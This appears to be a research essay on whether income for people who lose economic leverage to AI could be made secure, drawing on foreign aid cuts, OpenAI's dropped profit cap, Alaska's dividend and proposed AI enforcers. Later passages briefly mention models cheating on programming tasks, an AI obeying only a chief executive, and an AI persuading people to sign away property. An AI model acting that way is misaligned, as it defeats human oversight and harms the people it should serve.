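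Pettit holds that a slave is unfree however kind the master is, and *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) defends this view against a challenge from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. This is a claim about freedom, and an unfree slave can still eat well all his life. But Pettit's example also suggests a test for provision. Provision is secure if it would continue even if the provider's wishes, identity or circumstances changed. The slave's food supply fails on all three counts, because his master might turn mean, die or go bankrupt.

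No provision would pass a strict test of independence from other people's goodwill. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) describes three kindly masters who can interfere with a slave only if at least two of them act together. Simpson argues that the slave is still at their mercy, since two of them might join forces. The same is true of anyone who lives among other people. He concludes that freedom always depends partly on other people's virtue.

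It is more useful to treat the security of provision as a matter of degree. A pension that would end only if half the country's judges, soldiers and voters turned against it is safer than support that depends on one billionaire. But people without leverage still lack one protection. In Simpson's account of Pettit's theory, citizens' readiness to resist the state by voting, protesting and, if necessary, revolting is ultimately what keeps it from mistreating them.

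### A small risk every year

Suppose that each year there is a chance *h* that the provider withdraws for good. The chance that provision is still in place after *t* years is

(1 − h)^t

| Yearly risk of withdrawal (h) | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | practically 0 |

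With a yearly risk of 1%, someone who is 70 when the arrangement starts will probably never see it end. Her great-grandchildren probably will.

Nobody knows what *h*, the yearly risk of withdrawal, would be, but a long record of giving helps us estimate it. If 1% and 0.1% seem equally likely at the start, a century without a withdrawal raises the probability that the risk is 0.1% to about 71%. This requires a record from a time when the recipients had no leverage. A century of pensions paid to voters is weak evidence of what the same state would pay to people whose votes no longer counted.

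The formula also assumes that a provider who stops never starts again. If providers withdrew in 1% of years and each gap had a 10% chance of ending in any given year, people would go without about 9% of the time in the long run, and the average gap would last ten years. People can starve in a much shorter gap, as the Blackfeet did while Congress took two months to approve their food.

Part of the risk comes from succession. Suppose a human owner controls a fortune for 30 years and each heir has a one in ten chance of caring nothing for other people. Inheritance alone then adds about 0.3% a year to *h*. In an interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Trammell argues that family dynasties and inheritance would matter far more after full automation, because people could no longer work their way to a fortune. Succession can also improve matters, but only for people who were already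 badly treated, as in Oman when Qaboos overthrew his father.

An AI system need not die, and it could in principle keep the same values for thousands of years. But it might design its own replacement. If it did so every year and each new version had a 1% chance of losing its concern for people, *h* would be 1% even if no version ever changed its values.

Several independent providers would be much safer than one. If any one of three could support everyone, and each had a 1% chance of stopping each year, the chance that at least one was still giving after a century would be about 75%, compared with 37% for a single provider. The calculation fails if they could all stop for the same reason, such as a war or a change of fashion.

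### When givers grow more slowly

Competition could reduce the influence of generous owners even if none of them changed their minds. Suppose givers and non-givers each start with half of all wealth. Non-givers reinvest everything, and their wealth grows by 30% a year. Givers give some away, so theirs grows by 29%. After *t* years, the givers' wealth is (1.29 ÷ 1.30)^t times the non-givers'. Their share of the total falls to 48% after ten years, 32% after a century and 2% after five centuries.

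If they gave away a constant fraction of their wealth, their gifts would still be 13 times as large after ten years and over 100 billion times as large after a century. No economy could grow that much, but the gifts would clearly become much larger. A recipient who needs a fixed amount of food, housing and medicine, at prices that do not rise, has little reason to care that somebody else is getting rich slightly faster.

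The givers' shrinking share of wealth matters more to recipients if they need something that the owners also want and nobody can make more of, such as land. Suppose land goes to buyers in proportion to what they can spend. The recipients' spending depends on the givers' share of wealth, so despite their vast incomes, they could afford 37% less land after a century than at the start, and half as much after about 142 years. They could live with that for a long time only if they started with much more land than the minimum they need.

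Growth must also stop eventually, if only because energy and matter run out. If total wealth stayed constant while givers kept falling behind everyone else at the same rate, their gifts would halve about every 90 years once their share was small. Recipients would then get less in absolute terms, as well as a smaller share of the total.

A larger danger is that rich people can buy armies. Non-givers with 68% of the machines might take the rest by force, however large the gifts were the day before. They might also use their majority to rewrite the rules that protect the recipients' property.

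A giver could avoid falling behind rivals by reinvesting everything now and giving later, once the rivals had agreed not to fight. This would preserve the giver's goodwill, but people who needed food in the meantime would get nothing. If every owner had to give the same share, nobody would fall behind by giving, so nobody would need to wait.

### Who still counts

An owner can stop helping some people without giving less overall. Suppose he gives 1% of his income to "the needy", then decides that this means the needy of his own country. He still gives 1%, but the people he supported abroad lose that income. Gulf rulers have made a similar distinction between citizens and migrants for decades.

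Simpson gives an example of the opposite change, in which an excluded group gains acceptance. Members of India's lowest castes once risked being lynched for using the village well. He imagines a village where everyone has come to reject caste, so a man from one of these groups draws water without worrying about it. Only the villagers' convictions protect him, and the villagers could return to their old ones.

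People can also end up with less when owners extend their goodwill to others. If owners came to believe that AI systems deserved support too, and there were a hundred such systems for every person, splitting the same money equally would leave each person with about 1% of what they received before. The owners would have become more compassionate, and they might be right that AI systems deserve support.

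### What happened to foreign aid

Foreign aid is the largest long-running example of governments paying to help strangers who can't vote them out. Donor governments act partly out of goodwill, but they also want allies and fewer refugees, so aid should, if anything, last longer than it would on goodwill alone.

In 1969 an international commission proposed that rich countries give 0.7% of their national income in aid by 1975, or 1980 at the latest, according to OECD's *The 0.7% ODA/GNI target*. Most of these countries accepted the target, at least as a long-term aim, but most have never met it. *Official development assistance rises, although few countries meet UN target* reports that they gave about 0.25% by the late 1990s, after aid fell 21% in real terms in five years. The share was 0.29% in 2014, according to IPS's *Development Aid Flows to Poorest Countries Still Falling* (2015), and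 0.34% in 2024, according to OECD (2026).

In 2025 aid fell by 23.1% in real terms, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of donors' income. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) calls this the largest yearly fall on record. The United States cut its aid by 56.9%, which accounted for three quarters of the total decline, but 26 of the 34 donors gave less than the year before.

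The donors cut aid even though their economies grew by 1.7% that year. In 2020, when their economies shrank by 4.1%, they had increased aid by 4%, and the OECD's *Six decades of ODA* (2020) suggested that aid could "continue to be dependable in times of crisis". Even after the cuts began, forecasters underestimated them. The OECD had expected a fall of 9% to 17% in 2025, according to El País' *La ayuda al desarrollo registra el mayor desplome de su historia* (2026). By 2025, the countries planning cuts had already made most of the reduction that Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* had predicted they would make by 2027.

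OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) projects that foreign aid will fall by another 6.9% in 2026 and reach 0.21% of donors' income by 2028. It describes the cuts as policy choices, since aid would rise slightly if donors kept giving the same share of their income.

A fall this large has happened once in the 65 yearly changes the OECD has recorded since 1960. That suggests a risk of around 1.5% a year, although an estimate from one event could easily be several times too high or too low. The cut was severe, but the donors kept three quarters of the aid. Having several donors gave less protection than one might hope, because the five largest all cut their aid in 2025, which had never happened before.

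Rivalry between countries was partly responsible for the aid cuts. Military spending reached a record $2.9 trillion as aid fell, according to EconoTimes' *SIPRI Estimates a $179 Billion Gap Between Aid Needs and Commitments* (2026), and the OECD lists pressure to spend more on defence among the reasons for the cuts. Strategic interests also affected who received the remaining money. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, including money from EU institutions, while all of sub-Saharan Africa received $29.2 billion. Nearly half of Ukraine's total was loans under a single scheme, so the gap in gifts was smaller.

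### Projected and observed deaths

Two economists at the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, estimated 500,000 to 1,000,000 deaths from the American aid cuts in 2025 alone, according to the center's *US Aid Cuts Fueled Conflict in Africa*. *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), a study in The Lancet Global Health, projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 (uncertainty range 6.2 to 12.6 million) if aid keeps falling as it has been, and 22.6 million (16.3 to 29.3 million) if donors cut much more deeply.

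These figures come from models. According to CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030*, the Lancet study, for instance, starts from the finding that countries receiving more aid between 2002 and 2021 had lower death rates, with child deaths 39% lower. The study then assumes that removing the aid would reverse much of this.

A rise in observed deaths is harder to find, and deaths from AIDS have so far fallen. About 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illnesses in 2025, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026). New infections and deaths were both at their lowest in more than 30 years. The Financial Express's *World risks HIV resurgence as funding falls 18%* reports that international funding for HIV programmes fell by 18%, but total funding fell by only 6% because affected countries spent more of their own money. Rigby, a Reuters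 journalist, writes that countries filled the gaps in treatment and avoided the worst outcomes some people had predicted.

They did much less to replace prevention. The number of people taking medication to prevent HIV fell by 38% in the 62 countries with early data, according to the Daily Herald. Anyone infected as a result would usually live for years before dying of AIDS, even without treatment, so these deaths could not show up in the 2025 figures.

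Aid money that had already been committed also delayed the effects. The American aid agency USAID paid out 23% less in the 2025 fiscal year than the year before, but its new commitments fell by 43%, according to DevelopmentAid's *One year on*. Some deaths will never be counted. Jeremy Konyndyk, president of Refugees International, says in Madison365's *One year on from dismantling of USAID* that many of the clinics that used to record deaths have closed.

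The clearest measured harm from the American aid cuts so far is violence. In a working paper described by the Center for Global Development, Tan, Amarasinghe and Ubilava use a database of news reports on political violence and find that the cuts increased conflict in Africa.

The AIDS figures are good news, but they don't show that people without leverage would be provided for. Patients survived largely because their own governments could tax working people and buy the drugs. If AI had replaced labour and the owners of AI were the only source of income, nobody else could pay if those owners stopped giving. Malawi is closer to that position now, because it gets about 60% of its health funding from abroad. The OECD expects donor countries' direct health aid to Malawi to halve between 2024 and 2026.

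### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In March 2019 it set up a company that it controlled to raise money from investors, and it capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and later ones less. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose stated purpose was to benefit humanity.

OpenAI's profit caps were a promise for the situation in which people might lose their leverage. The caps would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, in which case most of the money would go toward benefiting the public.

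In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit would own some of them but lose control. Civic groups objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, were already examining the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control, but that the cap on investors' profits would still be removed. Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI development, but no longer did now that there were many companies.

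Investors were also pressing for the change. SoftBank had agreed to lead a very large investment in OpenAI in 2025, but could have invested much less if the company had not restructured by the end of the year.

The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time, and kept the right to appoint the company's board. It will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

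Whether the public gained or lost depends on how much the company eventually earns for its owners. OpenAI has not published the sum of all the caps, so the table is calculated as if investors and employees would have received the first $1 trillion. It leaves out any later change in the foundation's 26% stake, including any from the extra shares.

| Total paid to all owners | Non-profit's part with the cap | Non-profit's part with 26% of the shares |
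|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| $100 trillion | $99 trillion | $26 trillion |

The foundation is better off with shares than with its original claim on profits if OpenAI is merely a very successful company. It is much worse off if OpenAI comes to earn a large part of the world's income, which is when people without work would most need the money. OpenAI can fairly say that $130 billion of stock is worth more today than a claim on profits that may never exist. But the original promise was meant for the extreme case, and it ended after six years, before that case arose.

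Only the part that somebody could enforce survived. The attorneys general could block the restructuring, and the non-profit kept control. The cap, which existed for the public's benefit, was dropped, and the public had no way to enforce it.

### What keeps people giving

Some donors have kept giving for decades. In 2025 only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than the 0.7% target, and all four increased their aid that year. Habit is one likely reason. Once a country has an aid ministry, experienced staff and voters who think of generosity as normal, aid continues unless someone decides to stop it. Similarly, Oman's welfare state outlived the rebellion that had helped to start it. But habits can break, and Devpolicy Blog lists Sweden among the countries that have announced cuts over several years.

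Reputation can also keep a reluctant giver giving, if he cares what others think of him. If only other owners were left to judge him, much would depend on whether they admired giving. Peter Thiel already tries to persuade other billionaires that the Giving Pledge is a mistake.

People who want to think well of themselves can be generous even when nobody is watching. When Hoffman and colleagues made giving anonymous in the dictator game, more than a third of the dictators still left some money, some of them presumably for this reason. But an owner can also protect his self-image without giving anything, by not finding out how people are living or by deciding that they deserve no better. Most members of Congress seem to have felt no guilt about the Blackfeet until campaigners told them what was happening.

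Optimists rely most on the argument that giving will cost little. A fixed income for everyone would take a smaller and smaller share of a growing economy, so givers would be less tempted to stop. Yet the American aid cut saved only about 0.1% of the country's output. Because aid cost so little, few American voters had a strong reason to defend it. A low cost protects recipients from a giver who would stop only to save money, but not from one who thinks the gift is wrong or loses interest.

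### An agreement among the owners

Owners might keep one another generous. In the "philanthropic equilibrium" that Trammell and Ho describe, owners cooperate only with other owners who make a yearly gift to the rest of the population. Suppose an owner earns 120 a year when the others cooperate with him and 100 when they refuse. If he gives away 5 a year, he keeps 115, but if he stops giving he ends up with 100, so even an owner who cares nothing for other people will give.

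Such an arrangement would solve much of the competition problem, because nobody would fall behind by giving. It could also let a few benevolent owners bind the indifferent ones to give, for as long as those few stayed benevolent.

But people who shun someone also lose his business, so they will do it only if they expect to be shunned themselves for letting him off. Trammell and Ho warn that a shock to the "history of play" could upset these expectations. Suppose a war breaks out and the owners excuse one owner from giving because they need his factories. If nothing happens to him or to those who excused him, the others learn that the threat of shunning was not carried out.

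Trammell and Ho also warn that the owners could renegotiate. If all ten agreed to drop the gift and kept cooperating, each would keep 120 instead of 115. Any owner who cared only about his own income would vote for this, and the people who would lose the gift would have no vote. Today, rich people who want lower taxes face opposition from voters who would lose services.

Technology could end the arrangement without a collective decision. If an owner's machines improved enough to earn him 118 without the others, he would be better off leaving, since he keeps only 115 if he stays and gives.

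Aid donors have had a common target for more than fifty years, and the OECD publishes how much each of them gives. Most donors miss the target, and they face no penalty for doing so.

Ten owners could sustain a rule against giving just as they could sustain a rule in favour of it, by shunning anyone who broke it. Trammell and Ho think norms of philanthropy might satisfy someone who was especially unworried about politics after automation. For anyone else, they suggest looking at ways to give people control of the machines themselves while that is still politically possible.

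## Can provision be made binding before leverage is lost?

Most of the people who might lose their leverage to AI still have it. They vote, pay taxes and can go on strike, and AI companies need customers, employees and permits. These people could use that leverage now to obtain provision that would be hard to take away later, much as a temporary threat of revolt won some nineteenth-century Europeans a lasting right to vote.

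### Who would have to break what

Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control people would get over the capital that produces their income. The table follows their order, from least control to most, and adds what would end provision in each case.

| Arrangement | What recipients control | What would end provision |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners go back on their word |
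| Universal basic income | Their votes for the lawmakers who tax the owners | Lawmakers repeal the payment, or the owners defy the tax |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Their votes for a government that owns shares | The government spends the returns on something else, or companies stop honouring its shares |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | People sell their shares, managers dilute them, or courts stop enforcing them |
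| Capital with an off switch | The machines themselves | Someone seizes the machines or disables the switches |

Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic government voting a large block of shares might steer a company more effectively than millions of citizens with a few shares each. A fund that holds shares also has an advantage over a tax, because it still receives dividends if a company moves abroad, while the company's home government may lose the power to tax it.

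The off switch is the only arrangement in the table that could work without a court. Trammell and Ho offer it mainly to illustrate the principle, and they warn that destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would carry immense risks if done badly. The switches would also have some of the weaknesses of strikes. A person who stopped one machine would lose her own income and hardly hurt anyone else, so people would have to act together. Their leverage would also shrink if new machines came without switches. If every machine had a switch at the start and the stock of machines grew by 30% a year, only 7% would have one after ten years.

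A government could hand out cash and let people buy shares or machines if they wanted security. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why that might not be enough. First, many people would save too little, because they are used to living on wages and trusting the state. Second, people tend to ignore how their purchases benefit others, and buying capital would also protect their neighbours, since a few owners with drone armies would endanger everyone. Third, the state could make some investments more cheaply, for example in private companies that don't accept small investors.

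Saving too little could be an expensive mistake. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten imagines investments returning a thousandfold in a single year. At that rate, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million a year later, while someone who spent it all would have only the next payment.

### A promise made before the profits

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed the Windfall Clause, which is meant to make philanthropy a contractual obligation. An AI company would promise, while its prospects were still uncertain, to give away part of its profits if they ever became extremely large compared with the world economy.

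Suppose a company owed nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of any profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of anything above that. If its profits reached 5% of world output, it would owe about 0.8% of output. At today's output, that would be about $1 trillion a year, or $126 for each person on Earth. If output grew a hundredfold, each person's share would be about $12,600.

Signing early is cheap because a company will probably never have to pay. If it saw a one in a thousand chance of owing $1 trillion a year, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year, and it might gain more than that in goodwill from employees and governments. But if it did come to owe the full amount, it would have a strong incentive to look for a way out of the promise.

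A charity named in the contract could sue a company that refused to pay. The company might try to avoid the obligation by moving its profits to a subsidiary that hadn't signed, or by spending so much on data centres that it reported little profit. Careful drafting could close these gaps, but it couldn't help against a company that was able to ignore the court. A company earning 5% of world output might own the systems that the courts and police ran on.

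OpenAI's cap on its investors' profits was the nearest real equivalent, and OpenAI abandoned it while the courts still worked. When the company first announced its restructuring plan, Alexander called the old arrangement "about as socially responsible as you can get" for an AI company. He suspected that OpenAI had originally meant to pay out the public's share as a basic income. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan instead had the non-profit support charitable work in fields like health care, education and science. That work might do a lot of good, but it would not replace anyone's wages.

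### Alaska's dividend

Alaska's yearly dividend from its oil wealth, paid to residents since 1982, is one of the longest tests of a statutory promise. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund and to forbid spending the principal. The dividend itself depends on an ordinary law that sets the amount by a formula based on the fund's earnings over five years.

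In 2016, after lower oil prices had left a large budget deficit, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The constitution generally forbids the state to earmark revenue. The court held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for dividends coming out of it. The legislature therefore has to approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it, regardless of the formula.

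The legislature has not followed the formula since. It paid $992 in 2020, $3,284 in 2022 (when oil was expensive), and $1,000 in 2025. The formula is still law and would have given each resident roughly $3,800 in 2025. The first dividend was also $1,000, but a dollar then bought about three times as much.

The recipients could vote, and they cared about the money. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% of voters opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but the legislature still refused to pay them. Voters also wanted schools and roads, however, and Alaska has no state income tax or statewide sales tax. So the state spent the money on public services, and residents got some of it back that way. The poorest lost the largest share of their income, since a $1,000 cut is 10% of a $10,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000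 income.

The fund itself did much better than the dividend. It has grown to more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. A governor was able to halve the dividend with one veto, but politicians can't spend the fund's principal without amending the constitution, which takes two thirds of each legislative house and a majority of voters.

People who still have leverage could therefore gain some protection by writing the payment itself into a constitution, as well as the fund that finances it. That would slow down a majority that wanted to spend the money on something else. It would do little to stop a ruler who ignored the constitution and had an obedient army.

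### Shares that nobody may sell

Universal basic capital would take the yearly decision away from politicians. Russia tried something similar. From October 1992, the government offered each of its roughly 148 million citizens a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Anatoly Chubais, the minister in charge, predicted that each voucher would eventually be worth two Volga cars. People could also sell their vouchers, and many did, for about $10. At that price, a buyer could have bought every voucher for about $1.5 billion.

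Selling a voucher could be a reasonable choice. Prices rose roughly 25-fold in 1992, so many families needed cash at once. Few people could judge what a share in a factory was worth, and they had little reason to expect its managers to pay dividends. Others put their vouchers into investment funds, many of which collapsed. By the end of the decade, a small group of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry.

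One remedy would be to make the shares inalienable, so that nobody could sell them, borrow against them or sign them away on a very long lease. Americans already can't sell their future Social Security payments, and Trammell and Ho consider similar limits for both basic income and basic capital. The main drawback would be for people with urgent needs, such as a patient who could not trade thirty years of dividends for an expensive operation this year.

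Congress made a similar rule for Alaska Natives. In 1971 it settled their land claims by transferring 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion to corporations they owned, and it barred shareholders from selling their shares for twenty years. Before the ban expired, Congress extended it indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The corporations have remained largely Native-owned. But some have paid large dividends and others very little, and children born after 1971 did not receive shares automatically.

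Births complicate a basic income too. It could cover every new child, but Alexander points out that someone would then have to limit how many children people have. Otherwise, one person with artificial wombs and robot nannies might have a million children, and society would have to support them all.

A ban on sales would have only partly protected Russians. Businessmen acquired several of the largest oil and metal companies through a separate scheme in 1995, in which the government handed over its own stakes in return for loans. Some controlling owners later issued new shares to their allies, which reduced everyone else's portion. Even a share that can't be sold can shrink this way from a thousandth of a company to a hundred-thousandth. Trammell and Ho mention giving small shareholders a veto over certain changes in company policy, which could prevent such dilution if a court enforced it.

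### Agreements that AI systems enforce

Judges, soldiers and officials would have to enforce nearly all of these arrangements, and labour-replacing AI might take over their jobs. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that AI systems could enforce an agreement for far longer than people could, for millions of years or more.

Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. A computer can store many exact copies of an AI system and compare them to correct errors. If developers learned how to make AI reliably pursue the goals they gave it, AI systems enforcing an agreement could keep the same goals indefinitely. When a dispute arose about how the agreement applied to a new situation, they could run a stored copy of the original AI and ask it. If these enforcers also had overwhelming economic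 and military power, nobody inside the society could overthrow them.

Correcting errors in this way could greatly reduce the yearly risk of withdrawal. Suppose there are five copies of an enforcer, each with a 1% chance of going wrong in any year, and the majority repairs any copy that does. The agreement fails only if at least three go wrong in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100,000. The agreement would then have a 99% chance of lasting a thousand years, compared with 0.004% if there were only one copy.

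This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Somebody who controlled all five could retrain them together, and the majority would then overwrite any copy that still retained the agreement. This is plausible, since researchers have already made a small language model more or less generous by adjusting its internal activity.

To rule out tampering, the enforcer would have to be stronger than anyone who might want to change it. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes such an enforcer for space colonies, where help or punishment from another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. Every ship would carry a superintelligent AI that enforced property rights and contracts, prevented a few catastrophic harms and otherwise left people to govern themselves. The AI would keep a decisive military advantage over the colony. It would also monitor large factories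 and new AI systems so that nobody could build anything that could interfere with it.

An enforcer of a basic income on Earth would need similar power over the owners. People would then depend on its designers having given it the right goals, because nobody else would be strong enough to correct a mistake. Forethought suggests letting legitimate authorities update the rules, for instance after a vote by everyone. This would give people leverage as long as the AI enforcer obeyed the vote. But anyone who could fake a vote or seize the authority could also rewrite the agreement or end it.

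Forethought also worries about a bug that all the AI systems share. Using different designs would make a simultaneous failure less likely, but it would raise the chance that at least one design was flawed. In space, a single flawed AI might let its colony destroy everyone else. Different designs would be more useful for enforcing an income, because AI systems deciding by majority could outvote a flawed one. Perfect reliability is not achievable today. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

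Even if the technology works, a permanent arrangement could bind people to a bad early decision. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore recommends making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. But if a guarantee of income expired after twenty years, people who had since lost their leverage would have to negotiate its renewal. A compromise would be to make a minimum income permanent and let everything else expire.

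### The distribution in AI 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A* combines several of these devices. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how, in the scenario, the United States and China audit each other's data centres and raise the permitted capabilities of AI at the same rate. When AI can do most white-collar jobs, American voters create a "citizen's dividend" pegged to computing power. It pays each person $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. Paying every American $1.6 million would cost about $550 trillion, more than four times the world's current annual output, so a dividend that large depends on the scenario's extraordinary growth.

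In the scenario, governments hand the "sovereignty layer" to AI systems around 2040, after years of research into making AI trustworthy. People still make everyday policy, but if a president attempts a coup, the AI that controls the nuclear missiles refuses to help. This would protect elections, which people could use to protect their dividend. But a lawful majority could still cut the payment, as Alaska's legislature did, and an AI that guarded only against coups would have no reason to stop it.

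Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, calls it a wish list rather than a prediction. It assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally would. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests smaller steps governments could take sooner. It warns that, in principle, someone could align the military and the whole economy to a single person. To make that harder, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and restrict uses of AI that would help someone carry out a coup.

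*AI 2040* would give everyone tradable claims to resources in space. Its supplement on space discusses a waiting period before people may sell, and the idea of allocating a tenth of the resources now, another tenth after a century and another after a millennium. Staggering the allocation would leave something for people not yet born and let governments fix mistakes between rounds. Critics point out that people might clone themselves to get a larger share of later rounds, so the rules would have to count clones as one person.

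Russia's experience suggests that a few buyers on Earth could come to own a large share of the claims, although some readers of the scenario doubt that buyers could ever afford more than a small part. When everybody receives the same unfamiliar asset at once and many want to sell, the price can fall until a few buyers can afford a great deal of it.

### Would property rights survive?

A share in a company is an entry in a register, and it has value only if people with power respect the register. So the case for giving people capital depends partly on whether property rights would survive the arrival of AI far more capable than people.

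Large owners have a reason to defend small ones. If a billionaire lets the government cancel the shares of a million ordinary people, she helps set a precedent that could be used against her. LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) is optimistic about markets and democracy even in the far future, and argues that they can commit to peaceful redistribution. It compares today's pessimists with Marx, who expected industrial capitalism to end in crisis. Since then, wages have risen greatly and political power has spread more widely. But employers and governments needed workers throughout that period, so Marx's mistake is weak evidence about a time when they don't.

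Defenders of property also argue that AI companies are already training their models to obey the law and the company's published rules. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey only him would have to get the change past his safety staff, his shareholders and the government. They add that the people in charge during the transition would mostly be rich, so they would want money to keep its value.

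Critics reply that current models sometimes break their rules, for example by cheating on programming tasks. A chief executive could replace his doubters with loyal staff over several years. He might not need to if the company as a whole put its own interests above everyone else's.

The critics' main argument is that legal rights can't be enforced against someone with more force. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, and the Spanish took it because they could. If an AI obeyed only the chief executive, a board with the legal right to dismiss him couldn't make him leave. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka's remark that property ownership has not historically survived changes this large. A clever enough AI might not even need force, because it could persuade people to sign their property away legally. Inalienable shares would at least protect them from that.

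Guive Assadi's proposal, which Mowshowitz discusses, is to let AI systems own property so that they have a stake in the legal system. That would give them a reason to keep the courts working, but much less reason to make sure the courts protect people's property, because the courts could protect AI systems' property without protecting anyone else's.

The shared interest of owners has the same weakness, because it protects small owners only if the large ones can't be sure where a seizure would stop. If large owners knew that the government would cancel only small holdings, or only foreigners' holdings, they would have nothing to fear. Georgia drew such a line when it took the Cherokees' land and gave white settlers secure titles to it.

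In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel assume that property rights will last but also call for heavy taxes on wealth. Mowshowitz regards such taxes as the "nice" way of not respecting those rights. A basic income requires that the state can take some of the owners' property, while basic capital requires that nobody can take the recipients' property. Both need a government and courts that can make powerful owners obey. If someone expects those institutions to last, Alaska's experience gives her a good reason to prefer shares in her own name to a dividend that depends on a yearly vote. If the institutions collapsed, her shares would be worth no more than the dividend, and she would need a machine she could physically stop or an enforcer that its makers could not retrain.
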